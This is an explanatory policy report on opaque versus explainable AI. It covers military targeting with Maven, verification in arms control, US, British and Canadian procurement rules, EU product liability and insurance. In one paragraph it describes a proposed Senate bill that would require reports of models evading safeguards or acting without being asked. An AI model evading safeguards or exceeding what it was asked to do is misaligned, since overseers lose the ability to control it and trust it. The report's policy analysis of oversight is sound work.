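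US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said strike missions had used Maven "across the entire battle space" and gave the same total for 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day. The Washington think tank estimated 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

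It is hard to say how much of this pace came from AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas War on the Rocks puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The pace also depended on the numbers of aircraft and missiles and on targets that planners chose before the war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports for the claim that Maven was crucial in Iran. There is better evidence that Maven saves labour. According to CSET, a team of 20 in an earlier demonstration did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

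Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, did not name the AI systems his staff used but said that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. However, intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, according to War on the Rocks. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which isn't long enough to check much of an explanation.

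None of these figures measures how often the targets were correct, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance. On the first day, US forces hit a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. It isn't publicly clear whether Maven or Claude suggested the target. If the cause was an old record of the building's use, a date next to the record might have helped, but an explanation of a neural network's calculation would not have.

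According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is deploying AI faster than it can evaluate it. In the latest public test results for Maven, from 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently tests weapons by about half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. The department also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The article nevertheless supports military AI and the removal of many of the old barriers. Its accuracy figures cover only one step in choosing a target, and Maven may have improved a lot in two years, but people outside the programme can't tell without newer test results.

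### NATO and China

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, one of which is explainability and traceability. Members agreed that AI applications would be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO or national authorities. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the principle also covers software that only advises people. But members decide for themselves what "appropriately" means, and the principle did not stop NATO from buying its own version of Maven in 2025. NATO reported that the purchase took just six months. The United States endorsed the principle as a member, so it is still formally committed to explainability, even though its own strategy leaves it out.

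Much less is known about China. In a paper to a UN arms-control conference in 2021, its government called for human control of AI weapons and for reliable, controllable technology. The same year, a committee under its science ministry published ethical norms asking developers to make algorithms more transparent and explainable, but it is unclear whether the People's Liberation Army applies anything similar. Tender notices show some of what the army wants to buy, but little about how it tests what it gets. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown, read dozens of Chinese journal articles about military AI for a 2024 report and found experts complaining about scarce data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. American critics make the same complaints about the Pentagon. The Chinese complaints suggest that the country has not stopped worrying about whether its AI works, but they don't show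 what its commanders would accept in a war.

### Is tested reliability enough?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system. The people who use it in the field need to train with it until they know when it works and when it doesn't, and an explanation may even make them overconfident. Similarly, the handler of a dog that sniffs out explosives cannot say what goes on in its brain, but she knows how often it has been right and how it behaves when it is tired or distracted.

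The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter view, at least of weapons that attack without further approval. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Tests show how a weapon behaves under test conditions, but conditions in war may be different. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy could drop from 60% to about 30% in snow. An enemy will also look for conditions in which a system fails, as the Marines did with their cardboard box.

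Proving that a system is reliable also takes many tests. If it passes $n$ independent tests without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. They need about 3,000 perfect results to show that it makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 cases. If a new model arrives every 30 days, they must run 100 realistic tests a day. An error rate of one per 1,000 would still mean about 13 mistakes in a campaign with 13,000 targets.

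Readable rules don't guarantee safety either. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. A British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were too broad, and people could have read those criteria in advance. The apartment-price experiment discussed earlier also supports Wood, since volunteers who could see a model's weights were worse at spotting its large errors.

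Wood's argument works best for a system that does one job thousands of times, such as a gun that shoots down missiles. Testers can measure its error rate, and operators can learn how it behaves. The argument is much weaker for a language model that does many jobs and changes every few months, because operators' experience may be out of date by the time they gain it. Explanations would help here mostly because testers could use them to decide what to test. Once engineers knew that the robot had learned to recognise walking, they could guess that it would miss a crawling soldier too. The Pentagon now seems to put more weight on reliability than on explanation, which would be defensible if it had not also cut the office that measures reliability.

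### Would inspection give too much away?

Armed forces could all be safer if none of them used opaque weapons, but each would want proof that the others were keeping their word. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for such proof often prevents agreement. An inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it helps the other side attack. When no inspection can meet both conditions, states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Their main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw against him.

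Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two states would each gain 6 from an agreement. A state that cheats gains another 4 if nobody notices, and loses the 6 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability $p$, a state does better by complying when $6p > 4(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 40%. Each state must also expect to lose less than 6 from the secrets that inspectors learn, or it won't sign.

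| What inspectors see | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from a satellite | 90% | 1 |
| The outside of a drone | 5% | 0 |
| A drone's performance on a test range | 20% | 2 |
| A drone's code and weights | 80% | 9 |

A limit on missile silos passes both tests, but no method of inspecting the drone does. A drone looks the same from outside whatever software it runs. Its owner can load software that complies with the agreement for a test and replace it the next day. Inspectors who read the code and weights would learn much more, but their government could then copy the model or use it to search for camouflage that fools it.

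Opacity makes this trade-off worse. An inspector can learn what a weapon will do by reading a short targeting rule, but one who copies a neural network takes something of great military value and may still be unable to predict how it will behave. A complete ban on neural networks in weapons would be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to recognise one, but few armed forces would accept it because it would also rule out most image recognition.

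Inspectors can sometimes check one fact about a weapon without learning how it works. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Software could be checked in a similar way. A state could register a hash of an approved program, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program. An inspector could then check that a drone's software produces the same hash, without reading the software. A match would show that the software was the approved version, provided that the inspector could trust the device doing the check and choose which drone to test. The inspector would still need another way to know that the approved version was acceptable and that the state had no undeclared drones elsewhere.

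States can also make promises without inspections if each has its own reasons to keep them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, but both have little to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. They would have more reason to break a similar promise about ordinary targeting, because a faster system may win battles.

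### What the 2026 review conference decided

Countries discuss limits on autonomous weapons mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. An expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. The conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

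Some delegations at the UN conference on "killer robots" objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" and did not agree to negotiate a treaty, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and any one of the 128 member states can block a decision, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains. In October, a call for negotiations had won the backing of 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

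Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would be the closest thing to an international limit on opaque autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

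The talks also cover only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Even a strict treaty could leave out Maven, because a person approves each target, even if she has little time to do it.

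## Can government purchasing rules favour transparent systems?

A government can insist on readable systems for its own use without a treaty, because it decides how to choose between bids. In the two-firm example, the opaque system won more often because it performed better. A buyer who also scores bids on inspectability (how easily its staff can follow and check a system) can remove or reverse that advantage. This works for contracts of any size, whereas a charge on opaque systems has to rise with what the winner stands to gain. But the American rules now in force mostly require documents about the supplier and its policies, and the newest focus more on political neutrality than on whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

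### Requirements, audits and payment

The bluntest rule is a minimum standard of transparency. A state could reject any criminal risk score whose formula its own staff can't read, which would exclude COMPAS however well it predicted. A minimum standard can also leave the buyer with no eligible product, as it would if a court demanded a fully interpretable language model.

A buyer can accept an opaque system but reserve the right to test and audit it. Houston's school district bought teacher ratings from the software company SAS and used them in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its algorithm secret. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let their case continue, partly because nobody outside SAS could recalculate a score. A right of access in the contract would have let the district check the ratings before relying on them.

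The buyer can also withhold part of the payment. If a city holds back $100,000 of a $1 million contract until it receives proper documentation that costs $30,000 to write, the supplier will write it. Whether the documentation makes the system more transparent depends on what the city asked for.

### Scoring two bids

Suppose an opaque bid scores 90 for performance and 20 for inspectability, while a transparent bid scores 84 and 80. If inspectability carries a share $w$ of the marks and performance carries the rest, the transparent bid wins when

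$$84(1-w)+80w > 90(1-w)+20w$$

which is true when $w$ is above 6/66, or about 9.1%.

| Weight on inspectability | Opaque bid | Transparent bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| 10% | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| 20% | 76.0 | 83.2 |

The threshold depends on the performance gap. If the transparent system scored 89, as it might in lending, an inspectability weight of 1.7% would be enough. If it scored 50, the weight would have to exceed 40%. Most buyers also give marks for price, but if both systems cost the same, only the relative weights of the other two criteria matter. With half the marks on price, inspectability would need only about 4.5% of the total.

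The opaque supplier now has a reason to look more inspectable than it is. It could add a program that writes post-hoc explanations and a thick manual, and so persuade the evaluators to raise its inspectability score from 20 to 70. The transparent bid would then win only if inspectability carried more than 37.5% of the marks. At a weight of 10%, the opaque supplier would need a score only just above 26 to win, so a small weight is very easy to defeat.

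Raising the weight makes inflation harder, but it can also lead the buyer to choose a much worse system. With a weight of 40%, the buyer would prefer a transparent system that scored 51 for performance to an honest opaque bid that scored 90. Measuring inspectability more carefully would work better. For example, the buyer could have each supplier train a copy of its system with ten hidden faults, such as a reliance on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, and count how many the buyer's staff can find. If they found two in one system and eight in the other, the scores would be 20 and 80. A manual would raise a system's score only if it helped staff find faults. This test would be expensive, so it makes most sense for large contracts or for systems that many agencies will share.

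### What American agencies must ask for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" systems, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety, or access to housing and credit. Agencies must train staff to oversee these systems, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. Officials can decide appeals more easily if they can see why the system reached its answer, which gives agencies a reason to buy transparent systems, although they don't have to.

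OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), only encourages agencies, "where appropriate", to seek documents that help with transparency and explainability. It defines explainability as an agency's ability to provide evidence or reasons for a system's output, and a post-hoc explanation might satisfy that definition.

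The rules on testing are firmer. Agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them keep evaluating performance and risk. For independent evaluations, agencies must choose their own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see. Such a test might well have exposed the X-ray network's fault without anyone having to follow its calculations.

OMB also strongly encourages agencies to specify the results they want and leave the method to the supplier. This usually makes sense for a buyer, but it favours whichever system performs best, regardless of how it works. OMB does suggest, in a footnote, giving credit for thorough documentation of how a supplier developed its model. This is meant to make it easier to change suppliers, but the documents could also help an auditor.

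The third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". It concerns large language models, which must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must request four things from anyone who offers them such a model:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
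- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, which can be an ordinary email inbox

None of these shows how a model got from a question to an answer. An agency that wants more can ask about the developer's standing instructions to the model, its content filters, its results on tests of political bias, and any changes made for a foreign government. It can also ask about features that make the model cite its sources. Citations help most with checking an answer, although a model can cite a good source without having relied on it. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, where practicable.

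Under OMB memorandum M-26-04, agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. They may also use suppliers' disclosures to score bids if they announce this in advance. An agency could therefore use the memorandum to reward inspectability, but it is not required to. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

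The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has gone slightly further. Its clause for language models took effect on October 19, 2026. If a model retrieves documents, reasons in steps or acts as an agent, the supplier must provide a summary of the steps the system records. This summary is not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* points out. Leading developers already show customers summaries of the chain of thought, so some may need to change little. The government can also run automated tests and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that significantly worsens bias, safety or accuracy, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

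After receiving more than 75 comments on this clause over the summer, GSA made several changes that industry wanted. It dropped most of the language about neutrality and, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), limited the clause to purchases in which a language model is a material feature. One trade group, CGP (2026), had objected that most contractors build products around other companies' models and can't make the developers disclose intermediate steps. The objection is fair, but it also shows how hard it is for a buyer to get disclosure from a developer through a reseller. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says that contractors remain responsible under the final clause even when they don't control the underlying model.

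### The Pentagon's documents and tests

On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon sent its buyers three templates for applying M-26-04. One is for choosing which disclosures a purchase needs, another lists what bidders should submit, and the third contains contract wording, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Suppliers may have to provide the same four items that OMB lists. Buyers can also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards, MeriTalk reports. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice that an output seems to break the principles.

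An officer with all of these documents still wouldn't know why a model had suggested a particular target. Buyers may also adapt the templates to the complexity and risk of a purchase, so one office could demand far more than another. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) warns that uneven enforcement could deter smaller contractors. Paperwork that costs $200,000 would take 20% of a $1 million contract but only 0.1% of a $200 million one. If small firms are the ones offering interpretable models, requiring more documents could leave the Pentagon with fewer transparent systems to choose from.

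The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has sought a tool to measure how AI models behave. As Peck describes it, the tool would test any supplier's model on military tasks, with poor communications and simulated attacks, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. The unit wants no built-in advantage for any type of model, so a transparent system would get credit for being readable only if that helped people do the job better. This is a sensible test of the claim Hatherley and colleagues made about doctors, and the experiments on people working with AI suggest that readable systems won't always pass it.

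Agencies also need staff to run tests and use audit rights. Six of the ten Pentagon officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field. But the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the vacancies in its responsible AI division, KJZZ reports.

A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million to report their security practices, who can access their models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would also have to confirm this information at least every 90 days, report thefts of weights within 72 hours, and report worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering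 that it was material.

The bill's seven-day rule could make readable models look worse than opaque ones unless the Pentagon treats frequent reports as a sign of good monitoring. A developer that can read its model's reasoning will discover more bad behaviour, and so have more to report, than one that can't. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote about it on October 8, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

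### Britain and Canada

British rules refer to understanding more directly. In 2020, the government's non-binding guidelines for buying AI advised officials to avoid "black box algorithms". Since February 2025, public buyers must choose the "most advantageous" bid under the Procurement Act, rather than the most *economically* advantageous one, which makes it easier to justify giving marks to systems that can be inspected.

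The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI, in November 2024. The rules apply five principles from 2022. One requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways for them to do so. This requires more of a product than an acceptable use policy does. But the 2022 policy also states that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and that the ministry must then be able to audit either the system or its outputs. An opaque model with well-tested outputs can therefore comply. JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff directly, but binds its suppliers only through the contracts those staff write.

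Canada has the longest record with such rules. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. A department can publish a general explanation of common results for a system at the lowest level, but must explain individual refusals at higher levels. If the department buys the system, it must keep the right to access and test the supplier's software and to let outsiders audit it.

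These rights should make a secret formula harder to sell to the Canadian government, but there is little evidence of their effect. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in use across the federal government. At the time, departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools fall outside the directive because they don't make decisions about individuals, but the difference is large enough to suggest weak compliance. The immigration department sorts some visa applications with rules that a machine-learning program derived from past cases and officers then reviewed, but it began testing this approach in 2018, before the directive took effect.

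The best evidence that public buyers can change products comes from construction. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet green standards. Private developers in those cities became more likely to use the LEED green-building certificate, and more local architects and other professionals trained in it. A similar rule for AI might create a supply of auditors and interpretable products that private firms could also use. But private firms may have less reason to use them, because customers seem to pay little extra for transparent AI, whereas landlords can advertise a green certificate to tenants. There is no clear case yet of a supplier replacing an opaque AI system with an interpretable one because of a purchasing rule.

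### When the supplier can say no

A buyer's influence depends largely on its share of the market. In 1962 the American government bought every integrated circuit the country's manufacturers sold, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, and the manufacturers built what it needed. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37%. It is a far smaller customer for general-purpose language models. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount in one year, such a contract would provide only 0.4% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual sales. Redesigning its main product to win that contract would make sense only if the redesign were cheap or other customers wanted it too.

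The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows the bargaining power on each side. They disagreed about the company's limits on using Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and warfare, not about transparency. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and risk losing the contract. It also had some leverage because military planners were using Claude in Maven when the Iran campaign began. But the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and in May it signed agreements with eight other companies. By October Anthropic was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the designation.

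The Pentagon could insist on its terms because other suppliers would accept them. It would have less power if it demanded something that every leading developer found burdensome, such as giving up latent reasoning. Several of the eight mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so fewer than eight could build an alternative. If every leading developer refused, the Pentagon would have to drop the demand or do without the best models. The rule could work if even one developer accepted it, provided that developer's model was good enough for the job.

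Agencies can also waive the minimum practices for high-impact AI, although they must track the waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Disclosure makes a waiver somewhat embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. All three memoranda exempt or largely exempt national security systems, and the Pentagon's January strategy set up a board to waive requirements that slow AI down.

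Governments have much more power over products made mainly for them. Courts and prisons are the likely customers for a score like COMPAS, and only public agencies need software to rank child-welfare reports or select benefit claims for investigation. These tools mostly work with tables of facts about people, where transparent models usually perform almost as well as opaque ones. If a few large states gave inspectability 10% or 20% of the marks when scoring bids, and measured it properly, a supplier that kept its product opaque would have few other customers.

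## Can liability, insurance and research funding close the gap?

Purchasing rules apply only to what governments buy. To influence what private firms buy from each other, a government can make opacity more expensive or shrink the competitive edge it brings. In the two-firm example, opacity became unprofitable if a charge added more than 6 to its cost, or if research cut the competitive edge from 10 percentage points to below 4. Each opaque system caused outsiders harm worth 20, so courts could impose a large enough charge by making its user pay for more than 30% of that harm.

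The two tools also work together. If the user pays a share $s$ of the outside harm, opacity pays when

$$V \times \Delta > 4 + 20s$$

where $V$ is the prize, $\Delta$ the competitive edge and 4 the user's own loss from accidents.

| Share of outside harm the user pays | Edge above which opacity pays, prize of 100 | Edge above which opacity pays, prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 points | 0.4 points |
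| 15% | 7 points | 0.7 points |
| 30% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 100% | 24 points | 2.4 points |

The table sets the harm that transparent systems cause outsiders at zero. If that harm were 12, opaque systems would cause only 8 more, and courts would have to make users pay for over 75% of the harm to change their choice.

### Is it negligent to use a model nobody can read?

Doctors owe their patients reasonable care under both contract and negligence law. German and American courts both judge a doctor by what a competent professional would have done, and this standard could favour either readable or opaque models. If the two are equally accurate, a court could reasonably find a doctor negligent for choosing the opaque one, because the doctor gives up a chance to catch the model's mistakes and gains no accuracy in return.

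The choice is harder when the opaque model is more accurate. Suppose that in 100 scans the readable model makes 10 mistakes and the opaque one makes 7. If the doctor catches 5 of the readable model's mistakes by checking its reasons, but only 1 of the opaque model's, then 5 mistakes remain with the readable model and 6 with the opaque one, so the readable model is the careful choice. If she catches only 2 of the readable model's mistakes, 8 remain, and a patient harmed by one of them could argue that she should have used the opaque model. A hospital's lawyers shouldn't assume that she will catch 5, since volunteers in the apartment-price experiment became worse at spotting large errors when they could see the model's weights.

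A doctor may be free to use an opaque model without having a duty to use it. A duty would probably arise only if the practice could afford the model, it fitted into her work, and studies in real clinics consistently showed that it outperformed doctors. An opaque model often won't fit into her work because she can't question its advice. A nearly perfect model might be an exception, especially if the hospital had a panel of specialists to decide cases where doctors disagreed with it.

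Negligence law is more lenient once a doctor has made a justified choice of model. If she overrules the model for good professional reasons, she isn't negligent, even if the model was right. If she follows it and it was wrong, she is liable only if a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake. This second rule somewhat weakens the case for readable models, because a competent doctor would notice fewer mistakes when nobody can see the model's reasons.

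Company directors have a similar incentive when they use AI to value a business they want to buy. Courts in both countries rarely punish a bad business decision if the directors informed themselves properly first. Directors who relied on a valuation they couldn't explain might lose that protection. All this rests on general principles, and firms can't estimate the risk well until judges have applied those principles to more machine-learning cases.

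### The Product Liability Directive

Strict product liability makes it easier for victims to win because they don't have to show that anybody was careless. Europe has had such rules for ordinary goods since 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends them to software, including AI, that goes on the market after December 8, 2026. A victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. An opaque model can make both almost impossible to prove, which protects the developer.

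The directive removes much of that protection. Suppose the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" misses a patient's lung disease. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has and to present it in a form she can understand. According to the recitals (explanatory notes at the start of the directive) in the Council of the EU text, the developer may also have to compile new documents for the case. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who can attend a hearing. If the developer withholds evidence it has to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

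Disclosure alone may not help her much, because the developer could hand over millions of weights that nobody can interpret. If proving the defect, the causal link or both is still excessively difficult, the court must presume them once she shows that they are likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of technology complex enough to cause such difficulty. She doesn't have to explain how the network works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The developer can still rebut the presumption, but that will be harder if its own engineers can't say why the network missed the disease.

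This could be enough to change the choice in the two-firm example. Suppose half of victims sue, half of those win, and winners recover all their losses. An opaque system's user then pays 25% of the outside harm, or 5, and opacity still pays. If the presumptions raise the success rate to 70%, the user pays 35%, or 7, and both firms do better with transparent systems. (The directive puts most of this cost on the developer, so it would reach the user through the price.)

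Developers of opaque models still have some good defences. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by pointing to a transparent rival. A developer also escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers will surely try this argument with neural networks, but showing that their own engineers didn't know of the defect isn't enough. Better tools for inspecting networks will also make the defence harder to use. According to the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

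A product that lacks legally required logs is also presumed defective. This should help people harmed by high-risk AI once the AI Act's postponed duties, which include keeping logs, take effect.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and several countries were late. Germany had made good progress by the end of October 2026, while Spain was still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft law, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

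### Lending and other harms that the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Someone wrongly refused a loan therefore can't claim for that, and Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't have used the directive against OpenAI. The directive matters most for medical AI and perhaps chatbots, and hardly at all for lending, where even a modest penalty might have changed which systems banks use.

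A second EU law might have filled part of this gap. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, under some conditions, presumed that the fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on it. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025. Claims based on fault now depend on each country's own law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains.

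Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on October 22, 2026, in which Socialists and Greens argued that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. The centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act relies mainly on duties and fines and does little to compensate victims. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

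Italy has gone ahead alone with rules on disclosure and a rebuttable presumption of causation, which anyone harmed by an AI system there has been able to use since September 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI as products, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) expects the Commission's final report only in late 2027.

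### Why liability barely reaches combat

Armed forces pay for very little of the harm their weapons do to outsiders. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for combat activities in wartime or for injuries that happen abroad. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Some of the families sued the government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected all their claims in 1992. The United States later paid the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million under a settlement with Iran, but never accepted legal liability.

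Suppliers have a separate defence for design faults. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition could favour opaque models, since a developer that can't see inside its model knows of fewer dangers it would have to disclose.

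In the two-firm example, $s$ is therefore close to zero for weapons. An army is itself harmed when an opaque system kills its own soldiers or misses the enemy, but the chance of having to compensate a bystander's family will hardly affect which system it buys.

### Do insurers charge more for opacity?

Most firms insure themselves against being sued, so liability affects their choices largely through the premium. Suppose courts make firms pay all 20 of the outside harm. An insurer that can tell the two kinds of system apart charges an opaque firm 20 and a transparent firm nothing (ignoring its own costs), and both firms choose transparency. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and has equal numbers of each, must charge every firm 10. A firm that switches to an opaque system then gains 10, loses 4 and pays the same premium, so insurance has removed the incentive that liability created. The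 insurer could restore it by making each firm pay 35% of any claim itself, which would cost an opaque firm 7, more than the net gain of 6 from switching.

Some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, told the newspaper that it wouldn't cover language models because they were too much of a black box. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

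When an insurance policy excludes harm caused by AI, the firm has to pay for all of that harm itself, which gives a rich firm a strong reason to be careful. The incentive is much weaker for a start-up with $5 million. If the start-up's system causes $100 million of harm, the company goes bankrupt and its victims bear the other $95 million.

Insurers that cover AI mostly ask for evidence of performance. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance against AI systems underperforming. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that pays for losses if a model does much worse than it did when the cover began. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, ties its insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. An opaque model can pass such tests, and there is no good public evidence that insurers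 charge lower premiums for a readable one.

A discount for readable systems would make sense if they led to fewer or smaller claims, but insurers have little claims history to show whether they do. Insurers also worry about many customers claiming at once. If 10,000 companies use the same language model, a single fault could hurt them all on the same day. Inspecting the model might help an insurer spot such a fault, but it wouldn't spread the risk.

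The new European rules could give insurers more reason to examine how the systems they cover work. The Italian decree lets a victim sue the liability insurer directly. Under the Product Liability Directive, an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over that person's claim where national law allows. A health insurer could pursue the developer of a faulty diagnostic system on behalf of hundreds of patients, with better experts than any of them could afford.

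### What did DARPA's explainable AI programme achieve?

Research on transparency can make readable models perform better, which shrinks the competitive edge of opaque ones, or it can make opaque models easier to understand. Tools for inspecting opaque models mainly reduce accidents, which can make opacity more attractive. If the edge were only 3 points, both firms would choose transparency, because each would gain 3 points from opacity but lose 4 to accidents. A tool that halved accidents would cut that loss to 2, so both firms would switch to opaque systems. Outsiders, who had been losing nothing, would then lose 10 points from each firm's accidents. With an edge of 10 points, both firms would already be using opaque systems, and the same tool would halve outsiders' losses. Such tools are therefore most valuable where no transparent system can compete, as with language models.

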